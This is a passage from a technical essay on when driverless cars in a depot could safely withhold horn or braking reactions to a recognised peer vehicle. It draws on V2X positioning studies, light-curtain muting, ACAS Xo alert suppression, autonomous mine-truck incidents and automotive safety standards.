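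Waymo's totals include crashes regardless of fault, so some may not involve a failure to detect anyone. In July 2026 in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo, according to a crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man died in Dallas in August after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither crash is in the totals, which end in June and cover five other metropolitan areas.

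The totals also leave out crashes that would matter for suppression. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, and excludes vehicles parked in a valid space. If Car A stayed silent while a visitor's van backed into a technician, the crash would not be counted. A fleet also cannot assume that its crash rate would stay as low once it began to hold back reactions, because those reactions may be part of the reason the rate is low.

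### Pedestrians and cyclists who transmit their positions

People could also tell cars where they are. ETSI (2023) specifies the VRU Awareness Message (VAM) for vulnerable road users (VRUs) in a separate standard from the one for cars. A phone, or a device on a bicycle, broadcasts its position, speed and heading, and can add the type of user. The pedestrian category includes somebody walking beside a bicycle, so the woman in Tempe would have counted as a pedestrian however a car's sensors classified her.

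According to *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (Ostendorf, Garlichs and Wolf, 2025), a pedestrian's or cyclist's device sends a new message after the same changes in position, heading or speed as a car, when a new vehicle comes too close, or after five seconds at the latest. A person walking steadily at 1.4 m/s takes 2.9 seconds to cover the 4 m that trigger a message, so a walking technician might send only one or two messages in the four seconds before Car B reaches Car A.

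The position in the message may also be far from the person. Varughese, Gorospe and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance*, placed a phone at a pedestrian's position, drove a small robot past it and compared the measured distances with the true ones. In each of three places they ran four tests, and the root-mean-square errors were:

| Place | Phone location | Bluetooth 6.0 | Ultra-wideband |
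|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 1.6 to 14.7 m | 0.7 to 1.5 m | 0.2 to 0.3 m |
| Near a building | 17.3 to 21.0 m | 1.4 to 2.8 m | 0.4 to 2.0 m |
| Under a roof | 20.1 to 22.2 m | 2.0 to 6.5 m | 0.5 to 1.0 m |

Near the building, the phone's errors varied by only 1 to 3 m around their average, so most of the error was a constant offset that averaging would not remove. A technician 8 m from Car A could appear to be in the next street. Saleh and colleagues give the accuracy needed to protect pedestrians and cyclists as 0.2 m for 95% of the time, with an alert within one second if the error exceeds 0.4 m. Even the ultra-wideband radios did not reach that accuracy in these tests.

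### Why silence does not mean that nobody is there

Many pedestrians and cyclists will not transmit their positions. In *Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2020), 5GAA expected phones with direct vehicle radio to become the most common way of protecting pedestrians. But ETSI published the conformance tests for its pedestrian and cyclist service, *Conformance test specifications for Vulnerable Road Users (VRU) awareness service*, only in July 2025. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) reports that phones and wearables still vary greatly in their support for vehicle radio. Cars can detect people who carry no device only with their own sensors or through reports from other cars and roadside equipment.

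A working device may still send nothing, because ETSI's standard requires it to stop sending and receiving while its owner is inside a car. If a passenger steps out of Car B, their phone has to detect the change before it sends anything, and the passenger may reach the lane first.

People in groups also send fewer messages. *Non-Negotiated Implicit ETSI VAM Clustering* (Valle, Bleckert and colleagues, 2026) explains that one device, the leader, can send messages for 3 to 20 people within about 3 to 5 m while the others stay silent. The group's message shows that people are nearby, but not where each of them is. The paper proposes a simpler way to form groups, in which a device resumes sending if it stops hearing the leader. In simulation, this used about 20% less radio capacity than the standard method and made vehicles aware of more people.

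A separate rule lets a cyclist skip messages for 10 to 50 seconds if a neighbour's last message looks similar enough. Ostendorf and colleagues, from Bosch and the Technical University of Braunschweig, simulated this in rush-hour cycling in Hanover. Without skipping, vehicles were aware of a median of 80% of the cyclists within 50 m. The standard's rule reduced this to 66.6%, and a version that compared only fresh messages reduced it to 71.4%. At a junction where a large building blocked the signals, vehicles were aware of only 22% even without skipping. Under the standard's rule, more than a quarter of the cyclists who skipped messages were over 4 m from the neighbour whose message was meant to cover them, and one was 9.9 m away.

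A short calculation shows how little silence proves. Let p be the chance, before Car A listens, that a person is near Car B, and q the chance that Car A would receive a message from that person. If Car A hears nothing, the chance that a person is there is

p (1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose p is 10%. If one person in five carried a transmitter and Car A heard 80% of them, q would be 0.16, and hearing no signal would lower the chance only to 8.5%. If everybody carried one, the chance would fall to 2.2% with the same 80% reception, but only to 8% with the reception at the Hanover junction.

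A message that does arrive is more useful because it gives Car A a reason to keep its normal reactions. But if phone positions near buildings are off by about 20 m, Car A would have to consider every phone that reports a position within about 30 m. One technician could then prevent it from recognising peers across much of the lot. A depot could reduce the 30 m distance to a few metres by giving its staff ultra-wideband tags instead. Car A would still have to use its own sensors to detect people without tags, such as delivery drivers or trespassers.

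## How other industries switch off a protection for a recognised object

Other industries faced versions of Car A's problem long before robotaxis did. A factory machine that stops for anything in its doorway has to let pallets in but still stop for workers. Airliners on parallel approaches have to fly close together without setting off one another's collision alarms, and driverless mine trucks have to work around human-driven vehicles.

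### Muting a light curtain

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a dangerous machine, which stops if anything interrupts a beam. A pallet would interrupt the beams, so the control system cancels the stop signal while the pallet passes, which engineers call *muting*. The machine-safety standard EN ISO 13849, as quoted by the German sensor manufacturer SICK, defines muting as a "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function by the safety-related parts of the control system. A worker who switches the curtain off with a key is therefore not muting it, and muting has failed if it continues after the pallet has gone.

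According to Leuze, another German manufacturer, it takes at least two independent signals to start muting, with a check on their order, timing or both. The rule comes from a specification by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which the IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018) replaced with updated muting requirements.

Suppose a conveyor carries a load 1.2 m long into a machine at 0.2 m/s, past four sensors. Sensors 1 and 2 are 0.55 m and 0.05 m in front of the curtain, and sensors 3 and 4 are 0.05 m and 0.55 m behind it. A typical sequence is:

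1. The front of the load covers sensor 1, then sensor 2, and muting starts.
2. The load moves through the curtain and covers sensors 3 and 4 before its rear end leaves sensor 1.
3. The rear end leaves sensor 3, and muting ends.

Muting lasts 6.5 seconds, and the load blocks the beams for six of them, so an engineer might set a time limit of eight. Under the rules in a manual from ABB, a maker of industrial controls, the machine must either lock out or stay stopped until somebody restarts it if the sensors respond in the wrong order or the time runs out. A signal or lamp must also show that muting is active. ABB notes that the sensors can be ordinary switches that are not fail-safe. One that sticks in the "on" position will break the sequence or exceed the time limit.

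These sensors cannot tell a pallet from a person. Because the control system recognises a pallet only by its size, place and timing, engineers must arrange the sensors so that a person cannot trigger them, according to Pilz's *Muting*. In the example, one person would have to cover two sensors half a metre apart.

While muting is active, the curtain protects nobody. A person could ride in on top of the load, or walk in beside it if the opening is wide enough. ABB relies on the layout to keep people out, which in practice means making the opening hardly larger than the load. A person could also follow directly behind the load and, if muting ended only when the curtain was clear, keep it active by interrupting the beams. The rules in ABB's manual therefore require something else to end muting as well, such as a timer or a sensor that the person does not cover. Once muting ends, the person's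 body in the beams stops the machine. These routes follow from the geometry, which does not show how often muting fails.

### Withholding alerts about one aircraft

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. It uses the replies to work out where each aircraft is, and can give the pilots two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* points out an aircraft that may become a threat, and a *resolution advisory* tells the pilots how to avoid it, for example by climbing. In TCAS II, the widely used version, aircraft that are intentionally and safely separated cause more than 80% of alerts, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

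Such alerts often occur at parallel runways. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the system tests whether another aircraft is within a set distance or soon will be. Near the ground, the distance is 0.2 nautical miles (370 m) and the warning time is 15 seconds. If two aircraft at the same height are 0.25 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots while one turns onto its final approach, the gap would shrink to 0.2 nautical miles in six seconds. This meets the test, even though the pilot is about to straighten up. Pilots often switch off resolution advisories for the approach to avoid this, which removes that protection against every aircraft.

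ACAS Xo, part of the newer ACAS X family, removes the protection for one aircraft. This prevents unwanted alerts when aircraft use parallel runways or when pilots keep clear of another aircraft by eye, according to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

Pilots choose which aircraft to exempt from alerts. *Evaluation of Flight Deck Procedures Used in the Designation of Traffic* (Estes, Ludvigsen and Helleberg, 2016) describes a test in which pilots did this in simulated approaches and departures, and air traffic control told half of them which aircraft to select. If pilots select the wrong one, they lose alerts about an aircraft that nobody meant to exempt. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, guards against this mistake in a related procedure for following another aircraft to the same runway. The controller names the aircraft by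 call sign, and the pilots find it on their equipment and report back before the controller lets them follow it.

Once the pilots have chosen an aircraft, the system can easily identify it. Each modern transponder has its own 24-bit address, and the system uses the reply carrying that address to measure the aircraft's distance. Car A has no such link between a message and what its sensors detect.

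Aircraft broadcast their positions, much as cars do. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) allowed ACAS X to base a resolution advisory on a broadcast position only after checking it by querying the aircraft directly. If the check fails, the system goes back to its own measurements. Broadcast positions had already caused false alerts in some TCAS II equipment, because processing delays inside the aircraft varied and made the reported position jump.

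ACAS Xo can apply different alerting criteria to a chosen aircraft, or the pilots can mark that aircraft "do not alert" and receive no alerts about it. All other aircraft still trigger alerts as usual. Under ICAO's proposals, the system also stops suppressing resolution advisories when it detects several threats at once.

When the system withholds a resolution advisory, the report it prepares for ground stations also includes a marker showing that it calculated the advisory but did not announce it. Investigators could therefore count withheld advisories and examine what happened next. There would be no record of the safety reactions Car A wrongly withheld unless its designers built in something similar.

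The proposals' evidence for ACAS X comes from simulations, in which it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%. That figure is for the ordinary version, ACAS Xa, so it shows little about approaches where pilots have withheld alerts. By April 2025, Europe had accepted both Xa and Xo for airline use, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

ICAO's experts also found a wrong error limit in the existing standard, even though aviation is heavily regulated. The standard allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that a track of an aircraft with a modern transponder matches no real aircraft at that distance and altitude. The experts proposed raising the limit to one in a thousand.

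### Mine trucks that share positions and paths

Mines have the closest equivalent to V2V radio. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The control system assigns each truck a stretch of road, called its *permission line*. Staffed vehicles in the same area transmit their positions and carry a screen that shows the trucks and their permission lines. Fortescue, an iron ore company, admits only specially fitted vehicles and trained people to its driverless zones, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

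A truck brakes for an equipped vehicle when the safety boundary around that vehicle crosses the truck's lane, not merely because the vehicle is close. The trucks' own obstacle sensors also stay on, so this is a weaker exception than muting or "do not alert".

Driverless trucks seem to have made mines safer. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years that spanned the introduction of driverless trucks, although the figure comes from the company's own records and other changes may have contributed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incident summaries that the state's regulator published for 2010 to 2021. In the most common type, a staffed vehicle entered a driverless truck's permission line. This happened in 18 cases, seven of which ended in a collision. Another ten cases involved trucks losing their grip on wet roads.

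The better-documented cases, including a later one from Queensland, had several causes:

| Date | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Truck turned into the path of a staffed water cart, and they collided | Driver did not know the truck's path |
| March 2016 | Water cart drove towards a truck, and they collided | Driver misjudged the room available |
| October 2018 | Worker drove a restarted truck into the path of a driverless one | Position broadcast began late |
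| February 2019 | Truck reversed into a parked truck | Communication lost, then restored |
| March 2019 | Empty truck slid into a loaded one | Wet road |
| December 2019 | Two trucks drove off as workers were about to board | Confusion after a communication failure |
| August 2023 | Truck reversed into a staffed excavator | Communication lost, then restored |

In the 2014 collision, the control room had told a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state workplace safety regulator WorkSafe WA, explains that the junction existed in the control system but nobody had marked it on the ground. The water cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver did not realise that the truck was about to turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and detected the cart too late to stop, and the cart's driver had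 minor injuries. The following year, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), listed unmarked virtual junctions among the risks that mines should consider.

Other drivers misread the screen or paid it too much attention. In 2016 the driver of a water cart saw a truck on the screen, decided there was enough room and collided with it. In 2019 another driver misread a truck's location at night and stopped 3 m from it. A third was looking at the screen instead of the road when their vehicle came within about 4 m of another. Robotaxis would avoid this kind of error because their software reads the other car's path directly, but a technician moving a car by hand could still make it.

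Communication failures are more relevant to a robotaxi fleet. In the cases in the table, the trucks stopped when communication failed, and the danger came when it returned or when staff tried to clear the fault. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes one such case from December 2019. A communications trailer failed, two trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to drive them away by hand. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the system was keeping the trucks out of a protective "bubble" around those vehicles, but staff believed the trucks themselves had lost contact. When staff deactivated the last of the vehicles that had lost contact, its bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator climbed into a cab and took control, while the other got out of the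 way. The trucks had not detected that anyone was about to board.

WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which a truck is safe to approach and make those states recognisable in the field. A truck waiting to continue looked much the same to the operators as one that had shut down.

Four years later, a driverless truck at a Queensland coal mine was waiting near an excavator when communication failed. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) reports that the excavator's operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. Communication returned while the operator was walking back, and the truck reversed into the excavator, damaging its arm. The chief inspector told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. The problem was therefore in the restart procedure, and the inspectorate asked mines whether they required someone to confirm by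 radio that people were clear before trucks moved.

The February 2019 collision is harder to explain. According to a press account that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, the reversing truck's lidar detected the parked truck after communication returned, and at first the reversing truck stayed still. It then reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues thought some kind of communication error had occurred between the truck and the control room.

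A missing position caused the October 2018 collision. After a driverless truck broke down on a ramp, a worker restarted it and drove it manually up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun transmitting its position, and the driver had no warning of this. Other vehicles would likewise lack the position of a robotaxi that left its stall before sending its first V2V message.

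None of the collisions in the table resulted from inaccurate coordinates. This suggests that even with the precise positioning needed to recognise Car B, a fleet would be exposed to late messages, badly managed restarts and vehicles that cannot follow their announced paths. A truck sliding on a wet ramp, for example, may transmit its position accurately even though its permission line has become useless. But the regulator chose which summaries to publish, and it may find position errors harder to identify than drivers' mistakes.

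### Recognition, duration and lost signals

The three practices differ in how they recognise an object and how long the exception lasts:

| | Light curtain | ACAS Xo | Mine trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as recognition | A load covers the sensors in the right order and time | Pilots select one aircraft with a known transponder address | A vehicle transmits its position through the site's system |
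| What changes | The curtain no longer stops the machine | Alerts about that aircraft change or stop | Trucks keep moving near the vehicle unless it crosses their lanes |
| How long it lasts | Seconds, with a time limit | One approach, typically minutes | As long as the vehicle is working in the zone |
| If a signal is lost | The machine stops and needs a reset | The system relies on its own measurements | Trucks stop, but may restart when the fault clears |

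Muting has the strictest limit on how long a protection stays off. It requires continuing evidence that the load is there, and if that evidence stops, a person has to restart the machine. In the mines, trucks could start moving again when contact returned or when staff removed a silent vehicle from the system, without anyone checking that the area was clear. A fleet that kept Car B's old identification after a radio dropout would make the same mistake.

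ACAS X has the best fallback for lost or doubtful broadcasts because it measures the same aircraft in a second way. In the depot, measuring the distance between cars by radio could provide a partial fallback if both cars had the equipment.

### Where the comparison with public roads fails

Light curtains, collision avoidance systems and mine trucks all depend on somebody controlling who or what comes near. Guards close off the gaps around a pallet, and mine operators can turn away a vehicle without a transmitter. ACAS detects only aircraft with transponders, which airliners have to carry. On a public street, people without transmitters can walk into the space beside a recognised car at any time. Car B doesn't fill its lane the way a pallet fills a machine's opening, so a rule copied from muting would lack muting's main protection.

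A depot is more like a mine, because the fleet operator can fence it, train the staff and put the same equipment in every car. But delivery drivers and trespassers can still get in, and the mine accidents involved trained, authorised people.

Car A also has only four seconds and nobody on board, whereas ACAS normally issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision, to pilots who can look out of the window and talk to a controller. Dropping suppression whenever several threats appear works in the air because that seldom happens, but a car in a busy street would often have to react to more than one road user.

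Stopping safely is also harder on a road. A factory machine or a mine truck can stop whenever a signal fails, though the site loses production. If Car A loses contact with Car B in the depot, it can go back to honking, and the worst result is noise at night. In moving traffic, braking hard after every lost message would endanger the driver behind, so a car would need to slow down gently when the radio link fails. That requires enough distance to stop without relying on the other car's plan.

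Finally, a mine has one operator who knows every vehicle's path and can change the traffic rules after an accident. Competing robotaxi companies share streets without a common operator, so each would need to know what the others' cars do when contact fails, and above all whether they wait or drive on when contact returns.

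## When a car may hold back its reaction

Even with very accurate positions, Car A can only estimate the probability that the approaching object is Car B. To decide whether to hold back its reaction, it has to weigh that probability against the harm each possible mistake would do.

### Weighing a needless reaction against a missed one

Let p be the probability that the object is something other than Car B, even though it has passed every check. If Car A honks, the honk is needless with probability 1 − p. If Car A stays silent, it misses a necessary reaction with probability p. On average, silence does less harm when

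p × cost of a missed reaction < (1 − p) × cost of a needless reaction

Rearranging this gives the decision rule:

p / (1 − p) < cost of a needless reaction / cost of a missed reaction

The left side is the odds that the object is not the peer. If one missed warning is as bad as 10,000 needless honks, Car A may stay silent only when those odds are below 1 in 10,000.

The harm of an error is how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for detecting a heart-rhythm disorder, where the harm of a miss is whatever harm it does beyond that of a correct detection. Likewise, if Car A doesn't honk when a honk would have changed nothing, the missed honk does no extra harm. Suppose one missed warning in 1,000 leads to an injury that a honk would have prevented, and an injury is as bad as ten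 million needless honks. Then a missed warning is, on average, as bad as 10,000 needless honks.

The result depends heavily on this ratio. In the medical study, the threshold for acting on a suspected case fell from 38% to 22% as the assumed stroke risk rose from 2.5% to 5.5%. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives an example in which an unnoticed collision is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, Car A could ignore an object with nearly a 10% chance of being a stranger.

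Car A may also be unsure of the odds. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same cost ratio to sort computer-security alerts, and sends very uncertain ones to an analyst even if they score slightly below the threshold. For Car A, the equivalent is to honk when it cannot estimate the odds well.

### The same match in a depot and at a kerb

If sigma is 0.5 m and a person is 1.5 m from Car B, the person falls inside the 99% gate with probability 0.45, as worked out earlier. If the software also labels a person as a car 1% of the time, and the two errors are independent, the person passes both checks with probability 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045. The real Car B passes both with probability 0.99, assuming the software always labels it correctly.

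The odds also depend on how often the object is a person in the first place:

odds after the checks = (share of people / share of peers) × (0.0045 / 0.99)

| | Depot | Busy kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the object is that person | 1% | 50% |
| Odds before the checks | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after the checks | About 5 in 100,000 | About 5 in 1,000 |
| Horn, if the limit is 1 in 10,000 | May stay silent | Must sound |
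| Brakes, if the limit is 1 in 1,000,000 | Must react | Must react |

The checks are equally good in both places, but a match at the kerb is about a hundred times more likely to be wrong. If the share of people at the depot rose above about 2%, as it might when a shift of technicians arrives, the car would have to sound its horn there too.

The label provides nearly all of the protection in this example, because it makes a person 100 times less likely to pass. The gate adds little, since a person is still about half as likely as Car B to pass it. With a sigma of 0.25 m, the gate would reduce the odds by a factor of about 940. The depot odds would then be about 1 in ten million, low enough to hold back the brakes as well.

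Other vehicles need their own calculation, because the label check does not exclude them. A visitor's van 2.5 m from Car B's predicted position falls inside the gate with probability 0.018, four times the probability that the person passes both checks. If 1% of cases involved such a van, the odds would be 1.8 in 10,000, above the limit for the horn. The limit could be looser for a van that would only dent an empty car, since that does less harm than hitting a person. Car A should multiply the odds of each possible stranger by the harm of ignoring it, add up the results, and stay silent only if the total is less than the harm of a needless honk.

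These error rates have to be measured in the conditions where the fleet uses the rule. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to confirm radar detections. Its designers chose a threshold that confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles, although a stricter one balanced misses and false alarms better. In daytime tests, about 77% of its confirmations were real obstacles. In the evening, street lighting and reflective surfaces reduced that share to 27%. Robotaxis return to their depots at night, so daytime error rates would be a poor guide.

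### When the label and the position are wrong together

The figure of 0.0045 holds only if a wrong label does not make a wrong position match more likely. Suppose a technician pushes a long tool trolley beside Car B while a van hides Car B from view. The trolley makes the detected shape long enough for the software to label it a car, and it also moves the middle of the shape towards Car B's predicted position. If every label error happens this way, every person the software labels as a car also falls inside the gate. The person then passes both checks with probability 0.01, and the depot odds rise to just over 1 in 10,000, so the horn must sound.

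More precise positions increase the error from assuming independence. With a sigma of 0.25 m, the gate accepts the person about once in 1,000 attempts, so independent errors would let the person through once in 100,000. If the errors share a cause, the probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The depot odds would then be about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher than calculated and too high to justify withholding the brakes.

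Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that the car-safety standard ISO 21448 lets developers count redundant checks separately only if they share no failure modes. They also point to a statistical model that allows for dependent sensor errors. Car A would do better to add a check that relies on different evidence, such as the random flashing pattern described earlier, which has a 1-in-1,024 chance of matching by accident. This check would reduce the depot odds to about 1 in ten million even if the label and position errors had a common cause. At the kerb the odds would be about 1 in 100,000, low enough to hold back the horn but not the brakes. These odds do not apply if the software has merged the person with Car B.

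### A recognised car can still hit Car A

Knowing that the object is Car B does not show that it will stop in time. Car A also has to check that the two cars' announced paths stay apart. At every moment t until the end of the plan, it needs

gap(t) − allowance > 0

where gap(t) is the distance between the two cars' outlines if both keep to their plans, and the allowance covers errors in position. In the earlier example, Car B planned to brake at 1 m/s² and stop 2 m short of Car A. With a sigma of 0.5 m and an allowance of three sigma, or 1.5 m, half a metre remains. If Car B planned to stop 1 m short, the check would fail and Car A would keep its normal reactions.

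Car A must then check that Car B keeps to the plan. Car B should start braking after two seconds. If it has not done so half a second later, it is only 0.13 m closer than planned, which is too little to notice when the position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. But its speed is 2 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, which a radar should detect. At that point, Car A has 1.5 seconds left before contact.

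An outside force can also push a car off its path. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* (2026) describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November, when a speeding vehicle struck a Waymo stopped at a junction. The impact pushed the Waymo into the next lane, where it hit a second stopped Waymo. Any plan the first car was sharing would have shown it standing still. The second car may have had no time to react, but the crash shows why sensor evidence should override a plan.

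### Whom the horn warns

Car B has no driver to hear a horn, so honking will not stop it unless its software detects horns. If Car B departs from its plan, Car A should radio it to stop, and move out of the way if the space behind is clear.

A honk aimed at a recognised peer can still be useful because people nearby can hear it too. A technician walking between the cars may not have noticed that either is moving, and a passenger may be about to step out of Car B. When two driverless trucks restarted unexpectedly in the Australian mine, their horns sounded near operators who were about to board. Car A should therefore keep its horn active if its sensors show anyone either car could reach in the next few seconds.

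Car B may also have a human driver, such as a technician moving it. Its radio would still send valid positions, but the car would have no reliable plan. Car B should report over the fleet's private channel that a person is driving, and Car A should then treat it as an unknown car.

Suppression may also improve safety. If the cars in a depot honk at one another all night, staff will probably learn to ignore the sound and may then miss a honk that matters.

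### Limits on each suppression

Car A should suppress its reaction to one track, never to an area. Everything else in the lane still triggers reactions, including an object that appears exactly where Car B was a moment ago. If the track suddenly changes size or label, Car A should stop suppressing its reaction, because the software may have merged Car B with another object.

Each reaction needs its own decision. In the depot example, the odds are good enough for Car A to silence its horn but not to hold back its brakes. A fleet also could not relax normal braking and rely on a separate emergency system to save a person on foot. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort system that brakes when something enters a corridor ahead of the car. In simulation, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a braking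 vehicle ahead, but it missed 8,387 of 34,663, about a quarter, when something crossed the car's path. The designers accepted these misses to keep false alarms rare, since they expected the car's main system to deal with most crossings.

Suppression should expire unless Car A renews it with a fresh message and a fresh match, much as a timer limits how long a light curtain stays muted. At ten messages a second, Car A could let suppression expire after 0.3 seconds, during which a person walks about 0.4 m. At one message a second, the limit would have to be slightly over a second, which is long enough for a person to walk the 1.5 m from Car B's side to the place where Car A expects Car B. A depot therefore needs the faster message rate for safety as well as for accuracy.

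If the message or the track disappears, Car A should return to its normal reactions at once. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) notes that a receiver can detect a broken link if the sender transmits at a known, regular rate. The paper also warns that having no information about an area is very different from knowing it is empty. When contact returns, Car A should restart the matching from the beginning. One failed check should end suppression, but restarting it should require several successful checks in a row. As a result, Car A will sometimes honk at Car B after a brief dropout.

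Car A should log every reaction it withholds, as ACAS X does for collision advisories. The record should include the message, the track, the size of the mismatch, the calculated odds and the sensor data from the next few seconds.

### Where the automotive safety standards apply

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of a wrong silence. A fourth, UL 4600, covers the overall argument that an autonomous vehicle is safe:

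| Cause or question | Standard |
|---|---|
| A hardware fault or software bug makes Car A reuse an old message | ISO 26262 |
| All the equipment works as designed, but Car A takes a person for Car B | ISO 21448 |
| Somebody forges Car B's messages | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Is the whole arrangement acceptably safe? | UL 4600 |

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. *Functional Safety for V2X use cases* (2021), by the vehicle-radio chip maker Autotalks, analyses radio messages that trigger warnings. It recommends ASIL B for the correctness of V2V messages, to prevent false alarms, and ASIL A for the availability of the radio link. When a car uses messages to hold back a reaction instead, a false message causes a missed warning, which is usually worse than a false alarm, so the fleet would have to redo the analysis and might need a higher grade for correctness.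 Link availability would matter less, because losing the link would only make the cars honk again.

The most important standard here is ISO 21448, which applies to hazards in systems that have no fault but whose sensing or design is inadequate for the situation (ISO, 2022). One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. Mistaking a person for Car B is the same kind of error, but it results in a missed reaction. The standard covers information a car receives by radio. It also requires monitoring after the system goes into use, which the log would support.

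ISO 21448 also requires developers to define an acceptable level of risk. One principle they may use is a positive risk balance, meaning that a system prevents more harm than it causes. That is hard to show for silencing a horn, which helps neighbours sleep but prevents hardly any injuries, so a fleet operator would have to argue instead that the added risk is negligible. Holding back needless braking could prevent rear-end collisions and falls inside the car, though an empty car moving slowly through a depot has little risk of either.

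UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. According to UL (2023), the American standards body that publishes it, the argument may treat a team of vehicles as a single system, provided this makes no individual vehicle less safe. The argument must consider misleading sensor data and communication failures. A developer who excludes a condition must also argue that the exclusion is safe. For example, a car designed never to drive in snow still needs a safe response to snow that nobody forecast. A fleet that bans people from its depot lanes would have to show what happens when somebody walks there anyway.

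Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, describes UL 4600 as an umbrella for the other standards. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. But it does not define how much risk is acceptable, so the company cannot take the ratio of 1 to 10,000 from it. The company has to choose a ratio and defend it to regulators and, after an accident, perhaps to a court.

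None of these standards specifies how one car should show another that its data are good enough for a safety function. 5GAA says that trust depends on the use, since data adequate for keeping a distance may be inadequate for something else. It also notes that European status messages have no field for the health of the components that produced the data. It recommends that senders transmit such evidence and leave the decision to the receiver, because responsibility should stay as close as possible to the vehicle that acts. In the depot, this means Car A's software remains responsible for its silence, even if Car B's message was wrong.

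### Marked areas, quieter reactions and wider gaps

The simplest alternative is to silence the horn inside the depot. The car news site Carscoops remarked in 2024 that Waymo had not thought to do this in its own lots. With a rule based only on location, the odds in the depot example would stay at 1 to 99, about a hundred times the limit for the horn. If the rule silenced the horn only for objects labelled as cars, the odds would fall to about 1 in 10,000, roughly at the limit. Matching positions with a sigma of 0.5 m does only about twice as well for a person 1.5 m from Car B, but much better for people further away, whom a location rule would ignore anywhere in the lot. In a fenced depot with few visitors, a location rule with a reliable label check could be a reasonable way to silence the horn, but it would not be a good reason to relax the brakes.

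Car A could also use a gentler reaction. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that emergency braking is frightening and can cause a rear-end collision, so manufacturers tune it to give very few false alarms and accept more misses. The paper proposes braking earlier and more smoothly, which makes a false alarm less harmful and allows more sensitive settings. The same reasoning applies to the horn. If a soft pip or a flash of the headlights disturbed neighbours a hundred times less than a honk and warned people just as well, the limit would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Car A would then have to give the gentle warning in the depot, but could withhold a full honk. A soft pip may be harder to hear beside a busy road but would suit a quiet depot at night.

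The best alternative is for the cars to plan their movements so that they don't trigger a reaction. Suppose Car A honks whenever a collision is less than four seconds away. If Car B kept its speed, in metres per second, to no more than a quarter of the remaining gap in metres, a collision would always be at least four seconds away and the horn would never sound. Car B would take about six seconds instead of four to reach its stopping point 2 m from Car A.

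This method does not require Car A to recognise anybody, so all its reactions can stay active. If Car B misjudges the gap, Car A honks needlessly, whereas a mistake in recognition can leave a person without a warning. Shared plans would still help the cars agree on who waits and who moves, and stagger their returns to the depot so that no queue forms outside. The method takes extra time and space, and it may not work in a very crowded lot or with a horn that triggers at a fixed distance. A fleet could then suppress reactions only in the encounters it could not plan around.

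### Testing the rule

Measuring by distance driven is as impractical here as it was for position errors. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how often they kill or injure people. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of the figures, which is that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles.

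These figures follow from a formula that also appears in ISO 21448:

required distance = −ln α / accepted rate

where α is the accepted chance that an unsafe system passes, and the system must complete the whole distance without a failure. The standard's own example uses 67% confidence, according to Betschinske and colleagues. Requiring 99% multiplies the distance by more than four. Applied to suppression, the formula gives similarly large distances. Waymo's record, described earlier, works out at one crash with an injured pedestrian per 39 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that suppression adds injuries no faster than that would take about 116 million miles (187 million km) without a single injury caused by the rule.

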